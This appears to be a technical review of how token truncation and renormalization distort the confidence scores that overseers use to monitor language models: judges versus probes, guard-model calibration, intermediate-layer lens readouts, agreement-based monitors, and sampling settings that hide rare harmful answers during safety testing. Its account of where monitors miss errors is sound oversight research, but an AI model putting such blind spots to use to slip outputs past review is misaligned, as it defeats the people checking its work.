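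The probe caught more errors than the judge in every experiment, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The gains on MATH are small partly because there was little room to improve. Llama got about half of those problems wrong, so checking 5% of its answers could catch at most about a tenth of the errors. The probe reached that limit, so practically every answer it selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of the judge's selections. For Gemma on GSM8K, using the probe lowered the share of wrong answers among those released without review from 4.7% to 3.3%.

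AUROC can hide such differences. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower than the judge's, 0.858 against 0.873, yet it caught 9.3 points more errors. Gulati and Wunder explain this with an identity. Let m be the share of answers reviewed, R the share of errors caught, F the share of right answers reviewed unnecessarily, and π the share of answers that are wrong. Each increase in m consists of some errors and some right answers:

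dm = π dR + (1 − π) dF

Averaging R over all budgets, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, then gives

∫ R dm = π ∫ R dR + (1 − π) ∫ R dF = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

The first integral is one half because R runs from 0 to 1, and the second is the area that defines AUROC. For a given error rate, AUROC therefore measures the errors caught on average over all budgets, and a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. An overseer who can check one answer in twenty should compare scores at that budget. The advantage was less consistent at larger budgets. When the reviewer checked 20% of the GSM8K answers, the data no longer showed a clear difference between probe and judge for Gemma or Qwen.

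The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, while the judge's score needed none. As Gulati and Wunder acknowledge, a fairer test would train a classifier on the judge's score and other visible features of the answer. Probes trained on one set of problems and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.040 to 0.270 lower than probes trained on the set used for testing, and the judge's plain score beat them in five cases out of six. The two sets also differed in the numerical precision of the models and the length limit on replies, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. An overseer without marked answers from the monitored system is safer using the judge's score.

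### When a label is missing from the list

An interface that lists only the likeliest tokens may leave out one or both labels, and the overseer's script then has to substitute a number. There are three common rules:

- Treat the missing label as having zero probability.
- Give it the smallest probability on the list, which produces the least extreme score that is consistent with the list.
- Use a neutral score of 0.5 if both labels are missing, and zero for a single missing label. Gulati and Wunder did this in their test of twenty-token lists.

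| What the list contains | Zero | Smallest value | Neutral 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES at 0.90, no NO, smallest value 0.0002 | 1 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| YES at 0.02, no NO, smallest value 0.01 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Neither label | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The choice is unimportant in the first row, where YES has most of the probability. In the second, it determines whether the judge looks certain or only leans towards YES. A zero can also break later calculations by making the log-odds infinite. OpenAI's placeholder of −9999 for a missing log-probability has practically the same effect because it becomes zero when a script converts it back into a probability.

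*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* used the smallest value for a missing option by default, and the comparison with zero described earlier showed little difference on the tasks tested. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescaled over whichever letters appeared, which amounts to using zero. Kong and colleagues rescaled over the answer options in lists of twenty tokens, but they don't give a rule for a missing option, which anyone reproducing the scores would need.

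*CorrectGuard*, a 2026 study of models that predict when a safety filter is wrong, avoided the problem by excluding from its calibration comparison methods that prompt a model with examples. They were excluded because standard interfaces generally don't return probabilities for arbitrary answers.

If a judge's output is scored 0.5 when neither label appears, the judge looks undecided, but it may have refused or started on something else. If the overseer reviews only outputs with a suspicion score above 0.8, the outputs given the 0.5 are released without review. It would be safer to record them as having no verdict and send them to a person.

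### Guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen prompts and responses for unsafe content. Most are language models fine-tuned to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and their confidence comes from the same rescaling. Liu, Huang and colleagues surveyed nine guards on 12 benchmarks in an early study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Each guard's average expected calibration error was between 0.144 and 0.285 for prompts, and between 0.114 and 0.280 for responses. Several guards put most of their scores above 0.9.

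Liu and colleagues fitted a correction temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by about 3 points at most, but raised it for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine. They also found that the guards' scores could depend on the prompt rather than the response being judged. When the response was only a space, three versions of Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% after a safe prompt, but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

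Liu and colleagues emphasize overconfidence, but on prompts designed to get around safety training, most of the calibration error of one guard, WildGuard, was underconfidence. Its F1 was 92.8% and its ECE was 0.349. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 1, so most of the 0.349 must be underconfidence. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, and an overseer who lowered the guard's confidence in response to this score would make the calibration worse.

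Newer guards have lower calibration errors, though researchers measured them on different benchmarks. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) still reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23 to 0.29 for versions of Llama Guard 3 after two kinds of training for robustness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard measures how probable the text is under each label, rather than predicting a label from the text, and converts the difference in log-probability into a score.

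This removes the problem of stray tokens, but the score is still a ratio, so a text that is improbable under both labels can get a confident score if it is much less probable under one of them. Lek and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their training objective and added a term that rewards assigning the text a high probability under the correct label.

Guards that reason before giving a verdict have a different problem, because the verdict can change when they reason again. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had one such guard generate its reasoning a second time, and 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed.

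By the time such a guard gives its verdict, its reasoning has already settled the answer. The label's probability therefore measures only how clearly that particular reasoning leads to the label, and leaves out the chance that the guard would have reasoned differently. The same caution applies to Kong and colleagues' method. Na's own guard avoids this problem because it gives no reasoning and computes its score in one pass from its internal representation of the request, the response and any image.

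A poorly calibrated guard can pass on too many cases when it is meant to decide the clear ones itself and leave the rest to a person. *UniGuard* (2026) tested this arrangement on a 0.6-billion-parameter guard trained with and without a term that rewards calibration. Without the term, the guard was very accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided so few that reviewers or a stronger model would have had to handle most cases.

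## How does truncation affect readouts from intermediate layers?

The judges and guard models above give their scores at the output, but some monitors use lens readouts, which are token distributions computed from intermediate layers. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropies of these distributions to detect hallucinations, and *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses them to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Both compute entropy over the whole vocabulary, so truncation doesn't affect them. People who read these distributions by eye, however, usually see only a few tokens per layer. When those tokens hold little of the probability, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one can inflate confidence far more than it does at the output.

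### Three ways to turn a hidden state into a distribution

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers, the hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

h₍ℓ₊₁₎ = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token, to produce the logits.

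The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these last steps early:

Logit lens: softmax(W norm(h_ℓ))

Applying the logit lens at layer ℓ is equivalent to setting the updates of all later layers to zero. It requires no training, but it assumes that directions in the hidden state mean the same thing at layer ℓ as at the end. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

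Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

Tuned lens: softmax(W norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens readout and the model's final distribution. The tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final prediction from the hidden state at layer ℓ.

The Jacobian lens dates from 2026 and comes from Anthropic. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it works as follows:

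1. For a hidden state at layer ℓ, compute how a small change in it would change the final hidden state at the same position and at every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix J_ℓ for the layer.
3. Multiply the hidden state by J_ℓ, then normalize, unembed and apply softmax as before.

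Jacobian lens: softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words the hidden state tends to make the model write at some point, not necessarily next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The Jacobian lens's numbers add up to one, but they aren't the probabilities of any particular event. You can check a tuned-lens reading of 0.40 against how often that token comes next, but there is no such test for a Jacobian-lens reading, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense. The paper treats the numbers as scores for ranking tokens, and describes the readouts in roughly the first third of the model as noisy and largely uninterpretable.

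### Normalization acts as a temperature

Many recent models use a form of normalization that divides a vector z by r(z), the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write out what this does to the logits of the Jacobian lens. In simplified notation, with Γ for the gains and w_i for token i's row of the unembedding matrix, the logit is

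logit_i = (w_i · Γz) / r(z)

The same formula covers all three lenses, with a different z for each. The divisor is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so it acts as a temperature. Nobody sets this temperature, and it can differ between layers and positions.

Doubling all of z changes nothing, because the numerator and the divisor both double. The implicit temperature rises when z grows in directions that hardly affect the logits. Suppose z has a squared length of 16, with 9 from directions that affect the logits and 7 from directions that don't. If a later layer raises the 7 to 91 without changing the components that affect the logits, the squared length becomes 100. The length grows from 4 to 10, and all log-odds shrink by a factor of 2.5. If only two tokens were possible, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 would become 0.69 and 0.31.

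Models do regulate their confidence in this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer. In GPT-2 Small, which has a 768-dimensional hidden state, these neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. To test whether the neurons work through the divisor, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the divisor free to respond and with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much, and in some cases most, of the effect.

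These neurons therefore change the entropy of the output while rarely changing the top token. Stolfo and colleagues found them in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. When a model continues a repeated passage, the neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off. A lens applied before the final layer does not include this adjustment, so the lens's confidence can differ from the model's even when both have the same top token.

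Normalization also hides how large an update is. *TriLens* computes entropy for the hidden state and for the separate updates that the two parts of each layer add to it. The lens first rescales each update to a standard size, so an update too small to affect the model can give as sharp a distribution as one that dominates the hidden state.

### Two layers that both show 0.40

Suppose a display lists the top five tokens at each layer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. At an early layer, the top token has a probability of 0.02 and the five together have 0.05. At a late layer, the top token has 0.38 and the five together have 0.95. To calculate the entropies, assume that the other four tokens have equal probabilities and that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary.

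| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Top five together | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Top probability, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, full (nats) | 11.60 | 2.22 |
| Entropy, rescaled (nats) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Rescaling multiplies the early probabilities by 20 and the late ones by 1.05. In the display, the model then appears to have formed its prediction by the early layer and kept it, even though the early distribution was close to uniform.

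The five raw probabilities would be enough to tell the layers apart without any assumption about the tail. No token in the early layer's tail can have a probability above 0.0075, the probability of the fifth token, so that layer's entropy must be at least 4.87 nats. The late layer's entropy can't exceed 2.22 nats.

Two layers that rank every token identically can also give different readouts because they differ in scale. The next table starts from the late layer and raises only the divisor r.

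| Divisor | Top probability | Top five together | Top probability, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 times larger | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 2 times larger | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

In the example, the late layer's distribution is flatter than the early layer's because its divisor is twice as large. The rescaled probability falls by only about a quarter between the two layers, while the raw probability falls by a factor of more than 50. Someone comparing the layers might wrongly conclude from the raw probabilities that the model had changed its prediction, when only the scale had changed, or from the rescaled ones that almost nothing had happened.

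A display can show the original probabilities without rescaling them. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens*, a browser tool for people without a research background. It shows the top token in each cell of a grid of layers and positions, and shades the cell by probability. The early cell in the example would be pale and the late one much darker. Clicking on a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens.

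### How flat are the early layers?

Early readouts depend on the lens as well as the model. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's distributions over many texts at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the average of the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, each token would have the same average probability in both. At most layers, the KL divergence between the averages was around 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model. The logit lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability. The tuned lens had far less of this bias.

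Removing that bias doesn't make early readouts informative. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models reading Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English, compared with about a third at the output. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early predictions.

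Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model starting from a statistical guess. Training the lens would encourage the same pattern, because when a hidden state contains little information about the next token, the readout that minimizes the average KL divergence is close to the overall token frequencies. The top token's confidence then mostly reflects how common that token is.

Their word counts allow a rough estimate of how much probability truncation would omit from an early readout. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of Wikipedia, and tokens outside the top 1,000 make up 35–40%. If an early readout matched these frequencies, a list of ten tokens would omit about three-quarters of the probability, and rescaling would multiply each entry by about four. Even a list of 1,000 tokens would omit more than a third. At the output, lists of twenty tokens omit between 0.02% and 5% of the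 probability on average.

The flattest distributions can occur in a model's middle layers rather than its earliest ones. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the logit lens at every layer of 12 models from four families, starting from a blank prompt and averaging over generated tokens. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the end, so a short list of top tokens would probably omit the most probability in the middle layers. The low entropy at the start doesn't necessarily reflect a confident prediction, because the lens may just be returning the input token, as it did for BLOOM.

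Ali and colleagues also counted how many tokens were needed to reach 60% of the probability at each layer. In four models, changes in this count from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. So when entropy rises, probability usually spreads out among the leading tokens as well as in the far tail, and a fixed-length list tends to cover less of it.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of top-k renormalization across layers, or to report how much probability a top-k list omits at each one. However, a layer's entropy can be used to calculate the minimum share omitted. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a layer with an entropy of 8 nats must have at least 55% of its probability outside the top five tokens. With a smaller share outside, the entropy would be below 8 nats even if probability were spread evenly among the top five and evenly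 among the remaining tokens.

Indirect evidence also suggests that a trained detector needs little detail about the tail. Ali and colleagues used entropies from all layers to tell whether a model was writing a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log. For Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.987 with Shannon entropy and 0.984 with the Rényi entropy of order 5, which depends almost entirely on the most likely tokens.

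However, they computed both from full distributions, so even the order-5 values reflect the size of the tail. In the display example, the order-5 entropy is 4.88 nats at the early layer and 1.20 at the late layer. After rescaling, it is 1.14 at both. Rescaling the list can therefore remove a detector's signal even if the detector doesn't need the individual tail tokens.

### Calibration changes from layer to layer

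Even without truncation, a lens can give accurate answers with miscalibrated confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (*Calibration Across Layers*, 2025) applied the logit lens to Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model, on the four-option exam MMLU. Accuracy stayed near 25% until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26, but expected calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 before falling towards the output. For a few layers, the model was about as accurate as it would get but more overconfident than at the output. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends in two Llama models and Mistral-7B. The pattern was harder to see on reasoning tasks, where accuracy kept rising with depth.

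Entropy neurons probably explain only part of this late correction. Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers moved the hidden state, and found that the average direction wasn't confined to those the unembedding matrix ignores. Adding a small amount of this direction to the hidden state lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. The same direction didn't work in Mistral or Llama 2, so an overseer can't use it as a general correction.

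Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found the same rise and fall in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, randomly assigning the two answers to the letters A and B. Accuracy was close to zero until the upper layers. Guessing between A and B would have given about 50%, but the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word, which counted as wrong.

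Singh and colleagues mainly define confidence as the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary, and they say Joshi and colleagues used the same definition. But Phi-2's 25% accuracy in early layers is what random guessing among only the four answer letters would give. The two studies may therefore have scored early layers differently, which would make their ECE values for those layers hard to compare.

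They also computed a second confidence by rescaling over A and B alone. For the large effects they report, the ECE under the two definitions differed by at most about 0.05. That is small compared with the main result, a rise in ECE of 0.23 to 0.35 when the articles were rewritten in the style of another publication. Accuracy fell to 56–69% of its original value, but confidence stayed high under both definitions, so an overseer would have had no warning from either. A difference of 0.05 can still roughly double a low ECE. On one set of original articles, Mistral-7B's ECE was 0.048 by the first definition and 0.101 by the second.

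This comparison covers only the final layer, where A and B presumably hold most of the probability. In the middle layers, the two definitions can measure different things. The full-vocabulary confidence may be the probability of a word such as "the", while the two-answer confidence is always at least 0.5, however little probability A and B have.

For some languages, an earlier layer seems to be better calibrated than the output. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. At the output, LLaMA3's ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in other languages. In English, calibration improved steadily with depth. In most other languages, it was best a little before the end, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model built for multilingual use.

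Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layers specialize in English at the expense of other languages. A change in effective temperature could produce the same result. Aya is overconfident in every language, so a layer with slightly lower confidence than the final one will tend to have a lower ECE, whether or not it separates right answers from wrong ones any better. LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English, so a late layer with higher confidence than the final one could also lower ECE there. Comparing AUROC by layer would help distinguish these explanations.

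They also define confidence differently from Joshi and colleagues, as the probability that each earlier layer assigns to the model's final answer. At an early layer with a nearly flat distribution, this probability is close to zero, so the ECE is close to the model's accuracy, which is 0.61 for LLaMA3 in English. If the probabilities were rescaled over the four letters, an uninformative layer would give the answer about 0.25, and the ECE would be about 0.36. Rescaling alone would therefore make the layer look much better calibrated.

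The printed formula also leaves out the final normalization. If the code does the same, the norm of the hidden state acts as an inverse temperature, so states with larger norms give sharper readouts. Part of the difference in readouts between layers could then come from differences in norm.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to track the probability of the final token across the layers of five models on 12 datasets, and found largely similar trajectories for certain and uncertain outputs. An overseer may therefore struggle to tell uncertain answers from certain ones by how they develop across layers.

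### Why ranks are safer, and what they hide

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, and so does dividing them all by the same positive number. Gong and colleagues use this to show that, under the formula above, the divisor can't affect a token's rank. Truncating and renormalizing also preserve the order of the remaining tokens. In the display example, the rank "first of five" is correct at both layers, but the probability "40% confident" is badly wrong at one of them.

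Older models such as GPT-2 are an exception, because their normalization adds a fixed vector after dividing. Each token's logit then has one part that shrinks as the divisor grows and one that stays fixed. Suppose these parts are 2 and 0 for token A, and 1 and 0.4 for token B, before dividing. A ranks higher when the divisor is 1 (2 to 1.4), but B ranks higher when it is 4 (0.65 to 0.5). In GPT-2 the fixed part is higher for common words, with a correlation of about 0.66 with log frequency, so a larger divisor moves common words up the ranking.

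A lens can look better than it is if it favours common words. In an independent test, the Jacobian lens ranked GPT-2's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which should have been its strength. But removing the fixed part worsened the logit lens's median rank for the right token at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of that lens's apparent success came from favouring common words.

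The test doesn't show which lens is better on larger models. It used at most 150 sequences to fit the Jacobian lens, instead of a thousand, and the larger model had only 355 million parameters. Using GPT-2 also favours the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues say works reasonably well on that model.

The text used to fit a lens can also change the ranking. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to the same model on English and on Chinese text, then applied both to identical hidden states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so for at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses gave different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

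The underlying meaning was often the same in the English and German lenses. He and colleagues broke each token's score down into features that several tokens have in common, and at one layer the two lenses had the same dominant feature for 81% of prompts. A top token in English is therefore weak evidence that the model is computing in English, and a change in the top token after refitting a lens doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed.

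A rank also doesn't show how close the scores are. Two tokens with scores of 0.0201 and 0.0200 have the same ranks as two with scores of 0.90 and 0.05, though a tiny change in the hidden state could swap the first pair. Truncation can also leave a relevant token off the list. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black", the first word of "black hole", eighth, so a list of the top five tokens would omit it.

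### When the total is more useful than the shares

In some cases the total that renormalization discards is the most useful number in the readout. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) defines "loudness" as the logarithm of the total probability, out of the whole vocabulary, that the Jacobian lens gives to a chosen set of words related to direction, such as "left", "up" and "horizontal". This is the logarithm of the previous section's label mass, with a much longer list of labels.

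They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models navigated small mazes. To learn which move a model would choose partway through its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off and made it answer. They then trained probes to predict that move from the hidden state. On GPT-OSS-20B, a simple probe trained at random positions was right 75% of the time at the loudest positions and 66% at random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. For Qwen, the figures were 43% and 35%. The relationship remained when they excluded direction words in the text and the tokens next to them.

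The lens barely distinguished the four moves. Dimofte and colleagues took the move it ranked highest at the layer with the most total probability on direction words, and that move was correct 27% of the time for GPT-OSS and 33% for Qwen. The total probability on direction words indicated where the information about the move was, but the ranking of those words was a poor guide to which move it was.

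Rescaling over the direction words would have made their total 1, and the loudness 0, at every layer and position. Keeping only a short list of words would also have distorted the total, because any direction word outside the list would count as zero.

Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer than for choosing positions. For GPT-OSS, the loudest layer was slightly worse than the best one, and Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that it was not clearly better than picking a middle layer. Their printed formula also omits the final normalization, so some of the variation in loudness may come from the length of the hidden-state vector. An overseer who wants to use loudness should save the full-vocabulary total and the divisor at each position before truncating or rescaling.

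## What do truncated samples hide from monitors that compare answers?

Lens readouts require the model's internals, and the scores in earlier sections require token probabilities. An overseer without access to either can still ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. Truncation can distort this agreement rate even though calculating it uses no probabilities, because the sampler has already cut the distribution each token was drawn from. The overseer can't tell from the text what was removed.

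### Turning agreement into a score

The simplest way to compare answers is to take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, this raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. An overseer can use the share of samples that agree with the most common answer as a confidence score, so 34 out of 40 gives 0.85.

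According to *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), this score estimates the total probability, under the sampler's distribution, of all reasoning paths that end in the majority answer. The score therefore depends on the sampler as well as the model. At a temperature of 0, the answers practically always agree, however uncertain the model is.

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning:

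1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Use a second model to judge whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go into the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings but only 0.33 over the two meanings.

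Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that counting the answers in each group works about as well as adding their probabilities, so the method needs only text. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

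### Why truncated answers agree more

If each answer in the Paris example is a single token, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 drops "London" because the two Paris answers already hold 0.9 of the probability. The semantic entropy then falls from 0.33 to 0. A monitor comparing ten truncated samples would never see "London", even though it would appear at least once in 65% of ten-answer sets drawn from the full distribution.

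Keeping only the likeliest tokens can't make two single-token draws less likely to match, because the truncated distribution majorizes the original. Truncation also tends to raise agreement between whole answers grouped by meaning, but it can lower it. For example, one meaning might have a common wording with a probability of 0.40 and many rare wordings that total 0.30, while a rival meaning has a single wording with a probability of 0.30. Cutting the rare wordings and renormalizing lowers the first meaning's probability from 0.70 to 0.57, and the chance that two answers agree falls from 0.58 to 0.51.

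Semantic entropy can become less useful when sampled answers agree more. Kuhn and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a version of beam search. With beam search, their measure of diversity fell from 0.490 to 0.258, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735. Like truncation, beam search favours likely text over unlikely text, but it is a different method.

### How cuts compound over a long answer

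Suppose a sampler discards 2% of the probability at every step of a 100-token answer. The answers it can still produce originally had 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the total probability. The other 87% belonged to answers containing at least one discarded token. The sampler multiplies the probability of every remaining answer by about 7.5 so that the probabilities sum to 1 again.

The table shows the share of the original probability that can still be sampled after truncation. Its first and last rows correspond to the lowest and highest average losses researchers have measured for lists of twenty tokens.

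| Discarded at each step | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

Many of the lost answers are probably rewordings of answers that remain. An overseer who groups answers by meaning therefore loses much less than 87% of what the model might have said, unless some meanings can be expressed only with discarded tokens.

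In practice, the discarded share ε varies from step to step. Renormalizing multiplies a surviving answer's probability by 1/(1 − ε) at each step, so some answers gain more than others. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse which of two answers is more probable. For example, suppose a model starts with A (0.5) or B (0.4), and the sampler keeps the two likeliest tokens at each step. After A, those tokens have probabilities 0.50 and 0.45. After B, they have 0.50 and 0.10, and the other 0.40 is spread thinly over many tokens. The likeliest two-token answer starting with A rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, while the likeliest starting with B rises from 0.20 to about 0.37.

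| Answer | Full distribution | Two tokens kept per step |
|---|---|---|
| A and its likeliest continuation | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B and its likeliest continuation | 0.20 | 0.37 |

A majority vote would switch from the first answer to the second. The second gains more because the model's probability was more spread out after B, so the sampler discarded more of it. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out the same cause, that the rescaling at each step depends on the probabilities of other tokens.

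Rescaling once over complete answers, instead of at each token, would avoid the reversal. Gareev and colleagues prove that, for some models, the KL divergence between these two kinds of sampler grows in proportion to the length of the text. For top-p, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/p) per token, or about 10.5 nats for 100 tokens at p = 0.9. They also approximated the sampler that rescales once for four Pythia models. In most settings its text was worse than the ordinary sampler's, and it tended to be shorter and more repetitive, so developers have little reason to remove the distortion.

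### A rare answer that never appears

Suppose a model responding to a dangerous request assigns probability 0.92 to a token that begins a refusal, 0.005 to a token that always leads to a harmful answer, and 0.001 to each of 75 harmless alternatives. A thousand samples from the full distribution would contain about five harmful answers, and the chance of finding none is 0.7%.

An overseer who finds none can calculate an upper limit for the harmful rate r. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

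(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.003

If an overseer sees no failures in a set of samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples. With top-p at 0.9, however, the refusal token alone has more than 0.9 probability, so the sampler keeps nothing else and every sample is clean, no matter how many are drawn. The 0.3% limit holds for the truncated sampler, whose true failure rate is zero, but not for the model, whose rate is 0.5%.

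| Sampler | Rate of harmful answers | Chance that 1,000 samples are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.50% | 0.7% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, after T = 1.2 | 1.1% | 0.001% |

If the deployed model uses the same sampler, the truncated rate is the one that matters, because it describes what users will encounter. The cut even works as a safety measure, but only while the settings stay the same. In the last row, the temperature rises from 1 to 1.2, with the model and the top-p setting unchanged. The refusal token's share drops to 0.79, so the cut now keeps other tokens, and the probability of the harmful answer rises from zero to about one in 90.

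Settings can also change by accident when a model moves between programs. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a program for running open models) and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. By default, llama.cpp also truncates before it applies the temperature. In that order, top-p would exclude the harmful token at any temperature, so a test in llama.cpp could miss a behaviour that appears in a program that applies the temperature first.

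Small samples reveal little about rare answers even without truncation. Ten unanimous answers rule out only disagreement rates above 26%, and forty rule out rates above 7%.

### Which distributions each sampler cuts most

In the example, top-k kept the harmful token and top-p removed it, but the reverse would happen in other contexts. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p because no single k suits every distribution. A small k removes too many reasonable words when the distribution is flat, and a large k keeps too many poor ones when it is peaked.

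Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that top-p cuts peaked distributions too heavily. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 excluded every other continuation. After "The", it allowed more than ten thousand words. By contrast, they found that epsilon-sampling, which keeps every token above a fixed probability, cuts flat distributions hardest.

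The next table applies the rules to the refusal example and to the heavy-tailed distribution from earlier sections, where 10,000 rare tokens share 0.40.

| Rule | Discarded, refusal example | Discarded, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 3.7% | 40% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 10% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 8% | 40% |
| Epsilon-sampling, threshold 0.0009 | 0 | 40% |

Top-p removes little probability, at most 1 − p, but in the refusal example the missing 8% includes every alternative to refusing. This matters for safety testing, because overseers often want to know what a model does in the few cases when it doesn't give its nearly certain response.

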